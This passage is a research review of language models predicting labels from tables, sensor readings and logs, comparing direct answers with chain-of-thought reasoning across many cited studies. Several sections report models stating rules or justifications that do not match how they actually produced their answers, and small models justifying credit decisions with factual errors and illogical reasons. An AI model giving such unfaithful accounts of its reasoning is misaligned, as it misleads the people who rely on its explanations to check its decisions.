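*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on two-label tasks with the TabLens benchmark. The main comparison uses 24 well-known public tables and 8 that appeared after October 2024, too late to be in the training data of the language models below. Each prompt described the task, listed one row and asked for a single 0 or 1, with no reasoning. The language models received no solved examples (zero-shot). The table gives their average AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last line shows TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, which received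 16 labelled rows.

| Model | 24 well-known tables | 8 newer tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed) | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 examples | 0.736 | 0.693 |

On average, Qwen3-8B does about as well as Qwen3-14B, and only the 1.7B model is far behind. Scores vary widely between tables, however. Qwen3-8B scored 0.982 at telling giant stars from dwarf stars but 0.529 on a bank's credit records, where Qwen3-14B scored 0.712. On postpartum depression, the 8B model scored higher than the 14B model, at 0.753 compared with 0.561.

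These scores overstate the models' performance because the paper flips any AUROC below 0.5, so 0.4 counts as 0.6. The paper's justification is that a consistently inverted ranking is useful once reversed, but a lender without labelled data wouldn't know to reverse it.

Another of the paper's tests uses artificial tables whose labels come from a randomly generated formula. The prompts include neither real column names nor solved examples, so a model has no information about which values go with which label, and its AUROC should average about 0.5. However, Qwen3-14B scored 0.602 on tables with 5 columns and 0.516 on tables with 50. Grushina and colleagues conclude that zero-shot prediction works on simple tables and breaks down on complex ones. Flipping seems a better explanation. If a model habitually answers 1 when the numbers are large, its answers will often agree or disagree strongly with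 a random formula of 5 inputs, and either counts as success after flipping. Strong agreement by chance is rarer with 50 inputs. The 0.608 that Qwen3-1.7B scored on well-known tables is therefore weak evidence of skill.

A stricter test is whether a model is more accurate than always giving the most common label. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) applied this test to versions of a Llama model, with four solved examples in the prompt. The version trained on general instructions beat that baseline on 39.5% of datasets, and the version without this training did so on 24.4%.

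Results on patient records vary just as much with the outcome being predicted. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on intensive-care records with more than 260 fields. With a direct prompt, Qwen3-8B predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.808. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.909 after training on 6,600 patients. On readmission within 30 days, Qwen3-8B scored 0.451, and none of the 15 models scored above 0.523, though some have hundreds of billions of parameters. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.733.

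In *ClinicalBench* (2024), models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters also did no better than chance at predicting readmission. Three of them had an F1 score of 24.92, the score a model would get by answering "yes" for every patient. On mortality, Llama3-8B had an AUROC of 95.5% but an F1 of 15.0%. It ranked the patients well but put the threshold in the wrong place, a weakness that Chegini and colleagues also found in small models reading text.

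### What the column names contribute

Without its field names, the loan application from the introduction would read "x1 = 2,400; x2 = 9,000; x3 = 36; x4 = 6; x5 = 3", and the permitted labels might be 0 and 1. No loan officer could classify it. Grushina and colleagues tested models on the 24 well-known tables after removing the column names, the task description or both. Again, the models gave no reasoning and saw no solved examples.

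| The prompt contains | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.625 |
| Column names only | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| Task description only | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.641 |
| Both | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.728 |

The bottom row differs slightly from the scores given earlier because the paper's separate analyses don't fully agree. The scores in the top row are close to those from flipping alone on the artificial tables, although a text value such as "Bachelor" can still provide a clue. Names and description together added 0.13 to the AUROC of Qwen3-8B but only 0.03 to that of Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest model either has learned less about these subjects or can't apply what it has learned to a row.

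Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, found a larger effect in bigger models. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B on six datasets, first with the real column and class names and then with generic ones such as "Feature 2" and "Class 0". Hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.1 percentage points. On loan records, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 70.5% to 34.0%.

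The models had no way of knowing which class was which when the names were masked, so the scores that fall well below chance don't show that they judged the rows badly. On a table of brain tumours with two classes, three of the four models got between 33% and 35% right without names, but the same answers would have been about two thirds correct if the classes had been numbered the other way round. Qwen2.5-72B still scored 81.5% on a personality dataset with everything hidden, probably because it happened to match the classes to the right numbers.

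Some loss is almost guaranteed in a zero-shot test, because the names are the only link between the numbers and anything the model learned in training. The size of the loss measures how much that background knowledge contributes. A model can rate an applicant with three missed payments as risky because its training data included many texts about credit, even if it has seen no customers of this particular lender. If missed payments predicted nothing among the lender's customers, the model would still treat them as a sign of risk and could still give a sensible-sounding reason.

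Having background knowledge about a subject is different from having memorised the table. Qiu and colleagues chose newer datasets to make memorisation less likely, including two that Kaggle, a data-science platform, generated artificially in 2025. They acknowledge that hiding names can't rule out memorisation, since a familiar heading could also help a model recall a stored record.

Labelled example rows can partly replace the names. With 64 in the prompt, the benefit of names and description for Qwen3-8B shrank from 0.132 to 0.023. The gains from adding examples soon diminish, however. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.700 with no examples to 0.769 with 16 and 0.790 with 64, while TabPFN improved from 0.772 with 16 to 0.845 with 64.

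### Network records

Field names help less when few people write about the fields. UNSW-NB15, a public dataset for detecting attacks on computer networks, describes each connection with 39 numerical fields and 3 categorical ones, including packet counts, timings and the protocol. In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) turned these records into short texts and asked models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters to label each one "attack" or "benign". The models gave a label and a probability, without reasoning.

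| Model | Prompt | Accuracy, % | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Zero-shot | 9.0 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Zero-shot | 45.5 | 0.313 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Instructions | 45.5 | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions and warning flags | 78.5 | 0.783 |

The first three rows fit the formula a/(1 + a) from the introduction, which applies when a model never correctly identifies one of the two classes. Rehman and colleagues confirm that these models frequently gave the same answer every time. Mistral's 9% is odd, though, because a constant answer should be right about half the time on the balanced samples the paper describes.

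The improvement in the last row came when the researchers added warning flags, computed from the raw numbers, to the start of each text. One flag marks connections that send far more data than they receive, and another marks bursts of packets. The researchers had therefore done a large part of the job before the model read the record, by deciding which patterns are suspicious and at what threshold. On 200 records, with the flags, the model caught 87 of 102 attacks and raised false alarms on 28 of 98 harmless connections.

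A Qwen2.5-7B run with flags was only 50.4% accurate on 2,000 records. Rehman and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to scale, but a model that reads one record at a time can't get worse because the list is longer. The gap between this run and the smaller one is also too wide to be sampling error, so the two must have differed in their prompts or in the kinds of record they drew. With its threshold adjusted on 300 records, the detector caught all 849 attacks in the other 1,700 but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless connections. XGBoost was 95.3% accurate on the official test file, though it was trained on 175,341 labelled records.

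A similar bias appears in computer event logs. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) reports that the smaller models it tested labelled nearly every event as anomalous. Mistral-7B was more precise but still misclassified many normal events.

### Learning a rule from labelled rows

A model without background knowledge has to work out the rule from examples. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied how well models do this when the column headings are just numbers. Their main model was Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model in early 2026, so small size can't be the only reason for the failures they found. The paper recommends purpose-built models for tables. Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, makes one called Nexus and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

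Each prompt contained a table with four fifths of its rows labelled, and instructions to analyse the relationship between features and labels and then predict the missing labels. The model had no tools and a limit of 16,000 output tokens. This is close to CoT prompting because the analysis comes before the labels, but the study included no direct prompt for comparison. Scores run from 0, for always guessing the most common class, to 1, for the best of eight standard methods on the same table. In the standard set-up, Claude averaged 0.42.

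#### Memorised tables

Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 small datasets, 17 of them real and most of those decades old. They first tested whether Claude had already learned the datasets by removing every row of one class from the examples and then asking for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot produce the missing label, so it must score zero, as all eight standard methods did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris flower and breast cancer tables, and to a large extent for wine and banknotes.

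This is strong evidence of memorisation, but there is another possible explanation. The instructions mentioned both class 0 and class 1, so if all the examples belonged to class 0 and the new rows looked different, a model could guess class 1 without having seen the table. Dropping the four datasets was sensible in either case. The researchers also dropped four others on which no standard method beat guessing, which left 11.

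Whether a table is memorised depends on the model as well as the table. Grushina and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini to fill in hidden cells of well-known tables that the models appeared to recognise. They called only one result a likely leak, in which GPT-4o-mini restored 53% of the cells tested in a table of US census records, compared with 38.5% by chance.

#### Four explanations that failed

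Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested four common explanations for poor performance on tables, changing one thing at a time:

- The classes overlap too much. The researchers moved one class away from the other in five steps until they no longer overlapped. Every standard method then did well, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.
- Flattening a table into text hides its columns. They added the correct answer as an extra column among up to 60 others. Claude found it and copied it almost without error, however wide the table was.
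- Long decimals confuse the model. Rounding every number to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.
- The model has too many rows to label at once. Cutting the number of rows to a half or a quarter left the score almost unchanged, at 0.41 in both cases.

#### Adding columns

The remaining explanation was the number of columns. To vary it, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces the original columns with random weighted sums of all of them. For the loan application, one new column might be 0.7 times the income plus 0.2 times the loan plus 0.9 times the missed payments. Using more of these sums preserves more of the original information, so a competent method should perform at least as well when columns are added.

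All eight standard methods did. Claude's score fell by about 0.009 for each extra column, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better on most of the datasets than guessing the most common class.

A second version of the test controls for the possibility that wider tables pose harder problems. The researchers expanded artificial two-column data to as many as 64 columns. Every new column was a mixture of the original two, so the underlying problem stayed the same. The standard methods held steady or improved, while Claude's score dropped rapidly.

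Random mixing makes the task unlike most real tables. In a loan table, two or three columns may be enough to decide most cases, and the answer-column test shows that Claude can pick out a single useful column from 60. After mixing, no column is useful alone. The result therefore concerns combining many numbers of unknown meaning. This is closer to reading raw network telemetry than a loan application with clear headings.

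How Claude makes its predictions remains unclear. On data with two columns, its answers matched on 91% of points with those of a method that copies the label of the nearest example, and Qwen3-235B behaved similarly. On the real tables, the closest of 252 standard models agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions.

#### Rules that the model states

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to explain its predictions on 20 artificial two-column tasks, whose classes form shapes such as spirals, rings and stripes. For each task, Claude saw 160 labelled points, predicted the labels of 40 more and stated the rule it had used, both in words and as a formula. The researchers drew the formula's boundary and judged by eye whether the predictions and the rule fitted the true pattern.

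| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The 4 tasks in the middle row are the clearest cases of unfaithful reasoning, because a rule with the wrong boundary can't explain predictions that follow the right one. In the other 10 failures, Claude hadn't found the pattern. Its rule was wrong about the data, but may have accurately described how Claude made its wrong predictions. Checking this would require comparing the rule with the predictions instead of with the true pattern.

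The reply format listed the 40 predictions before the explanation. This is answer-first prompting, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a model writes out a rule before applying it.

### Paired tests on rows, sensors and logs

Few published studies compare direct and CoT prompts for small models on table rows, sensor readings or logs, so there is little evidence on whether CoT helps these models classify structured data.

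In the closest match, Wang and colleagues tried several prompts on their intensive-care records with six models of different sizes. Adding solved examples beat the direct prompt in 41 comparisons, and asking the model to review its own answer did so in 38. CoT came behind both. These counts combine small models with much larger ones, so they don't isolate the effect on small models.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families with their built-in thinking mode on and off. The models predicted how individual people had answered survey questions, using other social and economic data about them. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points for any model, and only Ministral's gain of 1.6 points was statistically significant. Thinking raised the correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.504 to 0.590 in one Qwen 3 set-up,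 but Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction with thinking on. All three families include models above and below 10 billion parameters, so the results are not clear evidence about small models.

The results are very different when the task is to calculate something from a table. On *TableVista* (2026), a set of questions about images of tables, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 43.8% correctly with a direct prompt and 86.0% with CoT. The two scores come from different versions of the model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to think, so the gain can't all be attributed to the prompt. But GPT-5.4-mini gained almost as much, 42.1 points. This agrees with the finding by Sprague and colleagues that CoT mostly helps with carrying out calculations.

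*Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for IMU-based Fine-grained Human Activity Understanding* (2025) used CoT prompts to identify handwritten letters from accelerometer readings. LLaMA-3-8B did not improve even with solved examples, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 recognised 59.6% of letters written on a flat surface. There was no direct prompt for comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of CoT on either model from the difficulty of the task.

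*Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) used direct prompts on similar data, and the models scored close to chance. Simple classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states reached F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.67, so the models had evidently extracted useful information from the readings without using it in their answers. It is not yet known whether a written trace would help them use it, and a paired test would be a good way to find out.

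Reasoning can also lead a model to misread the task. *TopBench* (2026) gives models a table of past cases and asks them to predict the outcome for a new one, such as a patient who isn't in the table. Qwen3-Thinking sometimes assumed that the new case must be in the table and checked the rows one by one, noting each mismatch. A direct prompt prevents this kind of search.

A trace that stays on task can still get a row wrong. *ReSS* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of factual error in reasoning about tables: invented fields, wrong values and false comparisons. The first two appeared in the introduction. An example of the third, for the loan application, is "the loan is less than three months' income", since three months' income is 7,200 euros and the loan is 9,000. False comparisons are the hardest of the three to spot because both numbers can be copied correctly.

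## Tasks with a known hidden rule

In these tasks, experimenters invent a rule, generate examples that follow it and hide the rule from the model. They can then check separately whether the model found the rule and whether it applied it correctly. When a model mislabels a real loan application, it is hard to say what went wrong, because nobody knows the exact rule that links the fields to the outcome.

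Suppose the hidden rule is "deny anyone with two or more missed payments". The applicant from the introduction has missed three, so the correct label is "deny". A model that writes "the lender denies anyone who requests more than three months' income" also reaches "deny", but with the wrong rule. A second model that writes the correct rule but approves the applicant has misapplied it. Accuracy alone couldn't show whether the second model had failed to find the rule or to apply it.

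Most of the models in these experiments are large, so the results are better evidence about kinds of task than about model size.

### Learning an artificial grammar

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where CoT does harm, starting from psychology experiments in which people did worse when they put their thoughts into words. One of these uses an artificial grammar, a small network of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a string such as FDXDC. People who have seen enough strings can often recognise new ones from the same grammar without being able to explain how. In some studies, asking them to look for the rules made them less accurate.

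The researchers generated 100 grammars. Each prompt listed 15 strings from one grammar and asked whether a new string fit the same grammar. Half of the 4,400 test strings followed the rules, and the others had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%. In the CoT version, the model reasoned before answering yes or no.

| Model | Direct, % | CoT, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
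| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |

The two small models lost only about 2 points each, but their scores were already near chance without CoT. Llama 3.1 8B was 3.5 points above chance with the direct prompt, and CoT removed more than half of that margin, almost the same proportion as for GPT-4o.

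The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o with a direct prompt (94.0%) to a different model, o1-preview, which always reasons before answering (57.7%). The drop is still large for GPT-4o alone, which fell from 94.0% to 62.5% with chain-of-thought prompting on a sample of the same size. Random sampling doesn't explain the drop, since raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed GPT-4o's scores by less than a point.

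One of GPT-4o's traces contains a factual error that leads to the wrong label. The model wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the 15 were shorter. It then rejected a valid string for having only six.

### A general pattern with exceptions

In another task, a general rule fits most items, but only a field that identifies each item gets all of them right. A small invented example shows the difficulty:

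| Application number | Missed payments | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A17 | 0 | approve |
| B52 | 3 | deny |
| C08 | 0 | approve |
| D31 | 4 | deny |
| E96 | 3 | approve |

Suppose a model labels these five applications, learns the correct answers and then sees the same five again. It can get all of them right by looking up the application numbers, but if it writes "applicants with missed payments are risky, so deny E96", it gets E96 wrong each time. The rule is easy to keep using because it is sensible and correct for four of the five applications.

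Liu and colleagues tested this with 240 lists of ten vehicles, which models had to sort into two classes. Each vehicle had a unique licence plate, a description that matched its class 80% of the time (such as "drives on glaciers" for cold-climate vehicles), and three irrelevant fields. The model received the correct answer after each guess, and earlier vehicles and answers stayed in the prompt. It repeated the list until it completed a pass without mistakes or reached 15 passes.

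Compared with direct prompting, CoT raised the average number of passes needed from 2.9 to 12.5 for GPT-4o, from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. With CoT, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, the share that the general rule covers. The test included no small models, and the researchers found that even Llama 3.1 70B couldn't handle such a long conversation.

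This task is closer to structured classification than the grammar task is, because each item is a record with named fields. But looking up licence plates is useful only when the same vehicles return, and a lender mostly sees new applicants. A rule that is right 80% of the time is useful for them, and GPT-4o did better with CoT than without it on its first pass through the list.

A second version of the task weakens this defence of CoT. The researchers replaced the plate number with a plate type, 0 or 1, that always matched the class, so the rule would also work for new vehicles. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o learned the list in 1.84 passes on average. With CoT, it failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. It kept reasoning about the description, which sounded relevant, and missed the plate type, which had no obvious meaning.

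In the original version, telling GPT-4o to focus on the plate and check for earlier matches removed the difference between the two prompts, and both led to a perfect score on the second pass in all 15 trials. So the model could use the plate while reasoning, but the researchers had to know which field mattered before they could give this instruction.

### When deliberation hurts people but not models

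Liu and colleagues chose six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. CoT hurt models on three of them, including face recognition, where all six vision models lost accuracy and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The effects on the other three tasks were mixed or absent.

- Spotting a contradiction. People become worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first explain how both could be true. CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had started higher, lost 4 to 5 points.
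- Tilting glasses. People judge how far to fill a glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. CoT made no significant difference to any of the five models tested, probably because they have no sense of movement for words to interfere with.
- Choosing an apartment. People choose badly when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they saw only briefly. Models can reread the facts, and CoT raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but often because it never gave an answer.

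Like a loan decision, the apartment task requires the model to weigh many fields at once. But the prompt stated how much the tenant liked or disliked each feature, so the model didn't have to work out what mattered. It mainly had to add up the scores, and CoT tends to help with calculations.

Liu and colleagues tested whether human experiments are a good guide to failures of CoT by comparing their 50 results with 378 from the survey by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 survey results had a larger average loss than theirs. The test treats the 50 results as independent, though they come from only six tasks, and three of those tasks showed no consistent harm. Human experiments can help identify tasks worth testing, but the effect of CoT on those tasks still has to be measured.

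### Finding a rule and applying it

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, ran a broader comparison with 16 models and nine datasets. Each prompt showed a few inputs with their outputs and asked for the output of a new input. None of the tasks is classification, since the model has to write a list, a grid or a sequence of words. They include four small models, whose accuracy on four of the datasets was as follows, with the direct prompt first and CoT second:

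| Model | List Function | SCAN | SALT | RAVEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 25.2 | 32.6 → 38.6 | 13.8 → 19.2 | 13.7 → 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 → 24.5 | 24.9 → 23.8 | 25.3 → 17.9 | 7.1 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 → 29.4 | 41.3 → 33.5 | 15.6 → 13.3 | 11.1 → 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0 → 9.0 | 21.2 → 17.1 | 14.9 → 11.8 | 1.5 → 0.0 |

In List Function, the hidden rule is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In SCAN, the rule turns commands into sequences of actions, and in SALT it turns English sentences into an artificial language. In RAVEN, the model must find the missing symbol in a pattern. Across all nine datasets, CoT lowered 29 of the small models' 35 scores, by an average of 4.6 points. The other models, which are larger or of undisclosed size, lost 5.4 points on average. The small models lost a larger share of their accuracy, about 30% compared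 with 15%, because they started much lower.

To find out which stage fails, Zheng and colleagues tested six of the models separately on stating the rule from examples and on applying the correct rule when given it. They checked the stated rules for List Function by running them as code. For MiniSCAN, a translation task with invented words, Qwen2.5-72B judged the rules, and its verdicts matched those of human checkers 97% of the time. On both datasets, the models were worse at finding the rule than at applying it.

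Newer models have the same weakness. When *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) added the core rule to the prompts for ten visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 51.1%. On the puzzles that required working out a rule from examples, it rose from 0% to 85.2%.

Small models may also gain less from extra examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on maths questions changed by a hidden rule. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 19.0% with no examples to 38.7% with 512, while GPT-5's rose from 19.8% to 87.2%. These figures suggest that a small model asked to write down a rule will often not have worked out the correct one, though they don't compare CoT with a direct prompt.

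### Why direct answers can win

A model that can't state the rule may still be able to imitate the examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CoT interferes with this because it puts a long text between the examples and the answer, and because the rule in that text is often wrong.

They tested the first idea by having models write irrelevant text before answering. The models recited up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down from numbers as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, so distance from the examples lowers accuracy by itself. But on two of the datasets, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than reasoning did, which means the content of the reasoning must also have been harmful.

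In a second test, the researchers kept the reasoning but moved it so that it no longer separated the examples from the answer. They took each model's own trace, deleted the final answer, and placed the rest before the examples in a new direct prompt. Accuracy was well above that of ordinary CoT but below that of the direct prompt without any reasoning, which again suggests that both the position and the content of the trace matter.

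#### Right answers from wrong rules

On MiniSCAN, the models found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but they answered 16.7% correctly with CoT. Many of the correct answers therefore probably didn't come from a correct rule. The evidence is indirect because the models stated their rules in a separate run and might have written different ones in the CoT run.

One example from List Function avoids this problem because the model wrote its reasoning, a rule in code and its answer in a single output. The hidden rule was to keep everything after the first zero, so the correct output for [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] was [53, 40, 93]. Llama-3.1-405B described a different rule, based on whether each number is larger than the next. Its code returns [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model answered [53, 40, 93]. The rule can't have produced that answer, so the reasoning is unfaithful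 even though the model wrote the rule first. Claude, by contrast, gave its wrong rules for two-dimensional tables after its predictions.

Zheng and colleagues attribute correct answers that follow a wrong stated rule to implicit reasoning, the unstated process that also produces direct answers. Among correct CoT answers, cases with a wrong stated rule and a correct direct answer were more common than cases with a correct stated rule and a wrong direct answer, by a factor of 7.5 on List Function and 3.6 on MiniSCAN. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model may get an easy item right by any method.

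The process a model leaves unstated may not involve a rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models sometimes succeeded at text games with almost no understanding of the rule, and attributes this partly to copying items from the examples. Copying would work poorly on a loan application unlike any in the prompt.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) presents ERIM-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model designed to state the rule behind a set of images and text. Among the models tested, those that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. This is a correlation between models, but it suggests that a small model's written rule can be useful if the model is good at finding rules.

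### Four games with secret rules

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied only the first stage, finding the rule. They wrote records of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack games that mixed ordinary rules with secret ones. In chess, for example, a piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In poker, five consecutive prime numbers might beat three of a kind. The model read the record of a game and stated the rules. GPT-4o judged whether the stated rules matched the real ones, and agreed with human judges in all 100 cases checked.

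The study compares four models that answer without extended reasoning with four trained to reason before answering. None is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules, but the reasoning models did worse than the others on the secret ones. On the six secret chess rules, GPT-4o averaged 41%, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both averaged 17%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 31%, compared with 14% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

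These comparisons are between models, not prompts. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its average on the secret chess rules stayed at about 41%. Their results are therefore evidence about models trained to reason, not evidence that a CoT prompt makes an ordinary model worse. A fairer test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this on tasks about the letters in a text, with one solved example in the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way.

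#### Three sources of error

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-mini into three groups. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 and agreed on 90. The shares below are the lowest and highest across the three models and four games.

| Error | Example from chess | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decomposition: the model investigates the wrong question | It checks whether pieces land on prime-numbered squares | 3–14% |
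| Wrong solving: it asks a relevant question but answers it badly | It measures a move as a straight-line distance of 7.28 squares | 79–95% |
| Wrong final summary: it finds the rule but misstates it | It identifies a diagonal step, then writes "vertical" | 1–8% |

"Solving" still means looking for the rule, not applying it. The most common solving error in every game was unnecessary arithmetic, which made up 40% to 61% of all errors. A comparable mistake with a loan application would be adding the repayment period to the number of missed payments. The other solving errors were rules based on too few examples and rules with no support in the record.

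The prompt may have encouraged some of these inventions. It told models to state the rule without words such as "perhaps", so a model that hadn't found the rule had to present a guess as a fact.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that too much reasoning must eventually increase error. They describe reasoning as a series of updates to a belief:

e_k = (1 − γα)e_(k−1) − γε

Here e_k is the distance from the truth after step k, α is how relevant the step is, ε is random error in carrying it out, and γ is how far the model shifts its belief. They conclude that the expected squared error E first falls and then rises. But if α and γ are constant and positive, their equation gives E_k = (1 − γα)²E_(k−1) + γ²σ², where σ² is the variance of ε. If (1 − γα)² is 0.36 and γ²σ² is 0.1, an error of 1 falls to 0.46, 0.27 and 0.20, then levels off near 0.16. It never rises, so the evidence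 for shorter traces must come from experiments.

#### Guided prompts

Jin and colleagues tried one remedy for each type of error. For decomposition errors, they told the model to list the pieces or cards, propose rules and check them. For solving errors, they gave it sample reasoning that looked for patterns without arithmetic. For summary errors, they limited the output to 1,000 tokens and told the model to stop once it had the answer. The table shows average accuracy on the six hidden chess rules, in per cent.

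| Model | No guidance | Decomposition | Solving | Summary | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17 | 22 | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 18 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Grok-3-mini | 11 | 14 | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 10 | 23 | 14 | 22 |

The sample of reasoning helped most, as expected from the error counts, and for two of the four models it worked slightly better alone than with the other remedies. With all three remedies, o3 overtook GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 overtook DeepSeek-V3. But the study doesn't report results for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 with the same guidance.

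The guidance also hints at the answers. The decomposition prompt suggests looking for a sequence of prime numbers, which is one of the secret poker rules. The sample of reasoning mentions diagonal moves, symmetry and alternating colours, which all appear in secret rules. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of rule to look for. Someone classifying real loan applications would have no list of secret rules from which to write such hints.

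## Checking small models' justifications by hand

Checking a model's stated reasons by hand is slow because someone has to compare every sentence with the record. The main evidence on small models and structured records comes from a single team at American Express. The team's annotations show that small models often justify credit decisions badly, but they are much weaker evidence that bad justifications are more common when the decision is wrong.

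### Three models and 100 customers

Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave German credit records to Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 (3.8B) and Gemma-2 (2B) and asked for a classification and an explanation, without showing them solved examples. They checked the explanations for 50 customers with good credit and 50 with bad credit. Depending on the model and class, 16% to 32% of explanations contained a factual error and 52% to 82% contained a logical inconsistency, meaning a reason that does not support the label. The table averages the two classes. Its last column comes from *Natural Language Inference as a Judge* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same team with the same models.

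| Model | With a factual error, % | With a logical inconsistency, % | Reasoning points per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 81 | 8.6 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 24 | 60 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 24 | 52 | 5.0 |

Llama may have a higher rate of faulty explanations than Gemma (81% versus 52%) simply because it writes more points per explanation, and a single bad point makes the whole explanation count as faulty. In the companion study, two annotators checked each of the 1,872 points and found factual errors in 72 (3.9%) and logical inconsistencies in 329 (17.6%). If every point had a 17.6% chance of being illogical, 81% of explanations with 8.6 points and 62% of those with five would contain at least one illogical point, which is close to the observed rates.

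The team also made the records easier to read by dropping outdated fields, such as amounts in Deutsche Marks, and replacing numbers with bands that showed where a customer stood relative to the others. These changes raised Llama's accuracy from 53% to 68% on a larger balanced set of customers, while Phi and Gemma stayed at 51%. The models also had fewer exact figures to misquote or compare wrongly, so factual errors may be more common in explanations of raw numerical rows.

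All of these explanations came after the label. The 2026 study used the answer-first prompt described in the introduction. The 2025 paper doesn't give the wording of its prompt, but Wu, Yuan and colleagues describe the first sentence of each response as the classification, and the statistics in the 2025 and 2026 papers are consistent with both using the same set of responses. The error rates therefore measure how well small models justify a label they have already given. Reasoning written before the label could contain more or fewer errors.

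### One answer for almost everyone

It helps to know which labels the models gave before asking whether bad reasons go with wrong labels. The 2026 paper reports only an F1 score for good credit and a misclassification cost. The label counts below are reconstructed from those two numbers, which are enough because each class has 50 customers.

Let g be the number of good customers whom the model calls good, and b the number of bad customers whom it calls good. The paper's cost formula charges 5 for each good customer called bad and 1 for each bad customer called good. This gives two equations:

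- F1 = 2g / (50 + g + b)
- cost = 5(50 − g) + b

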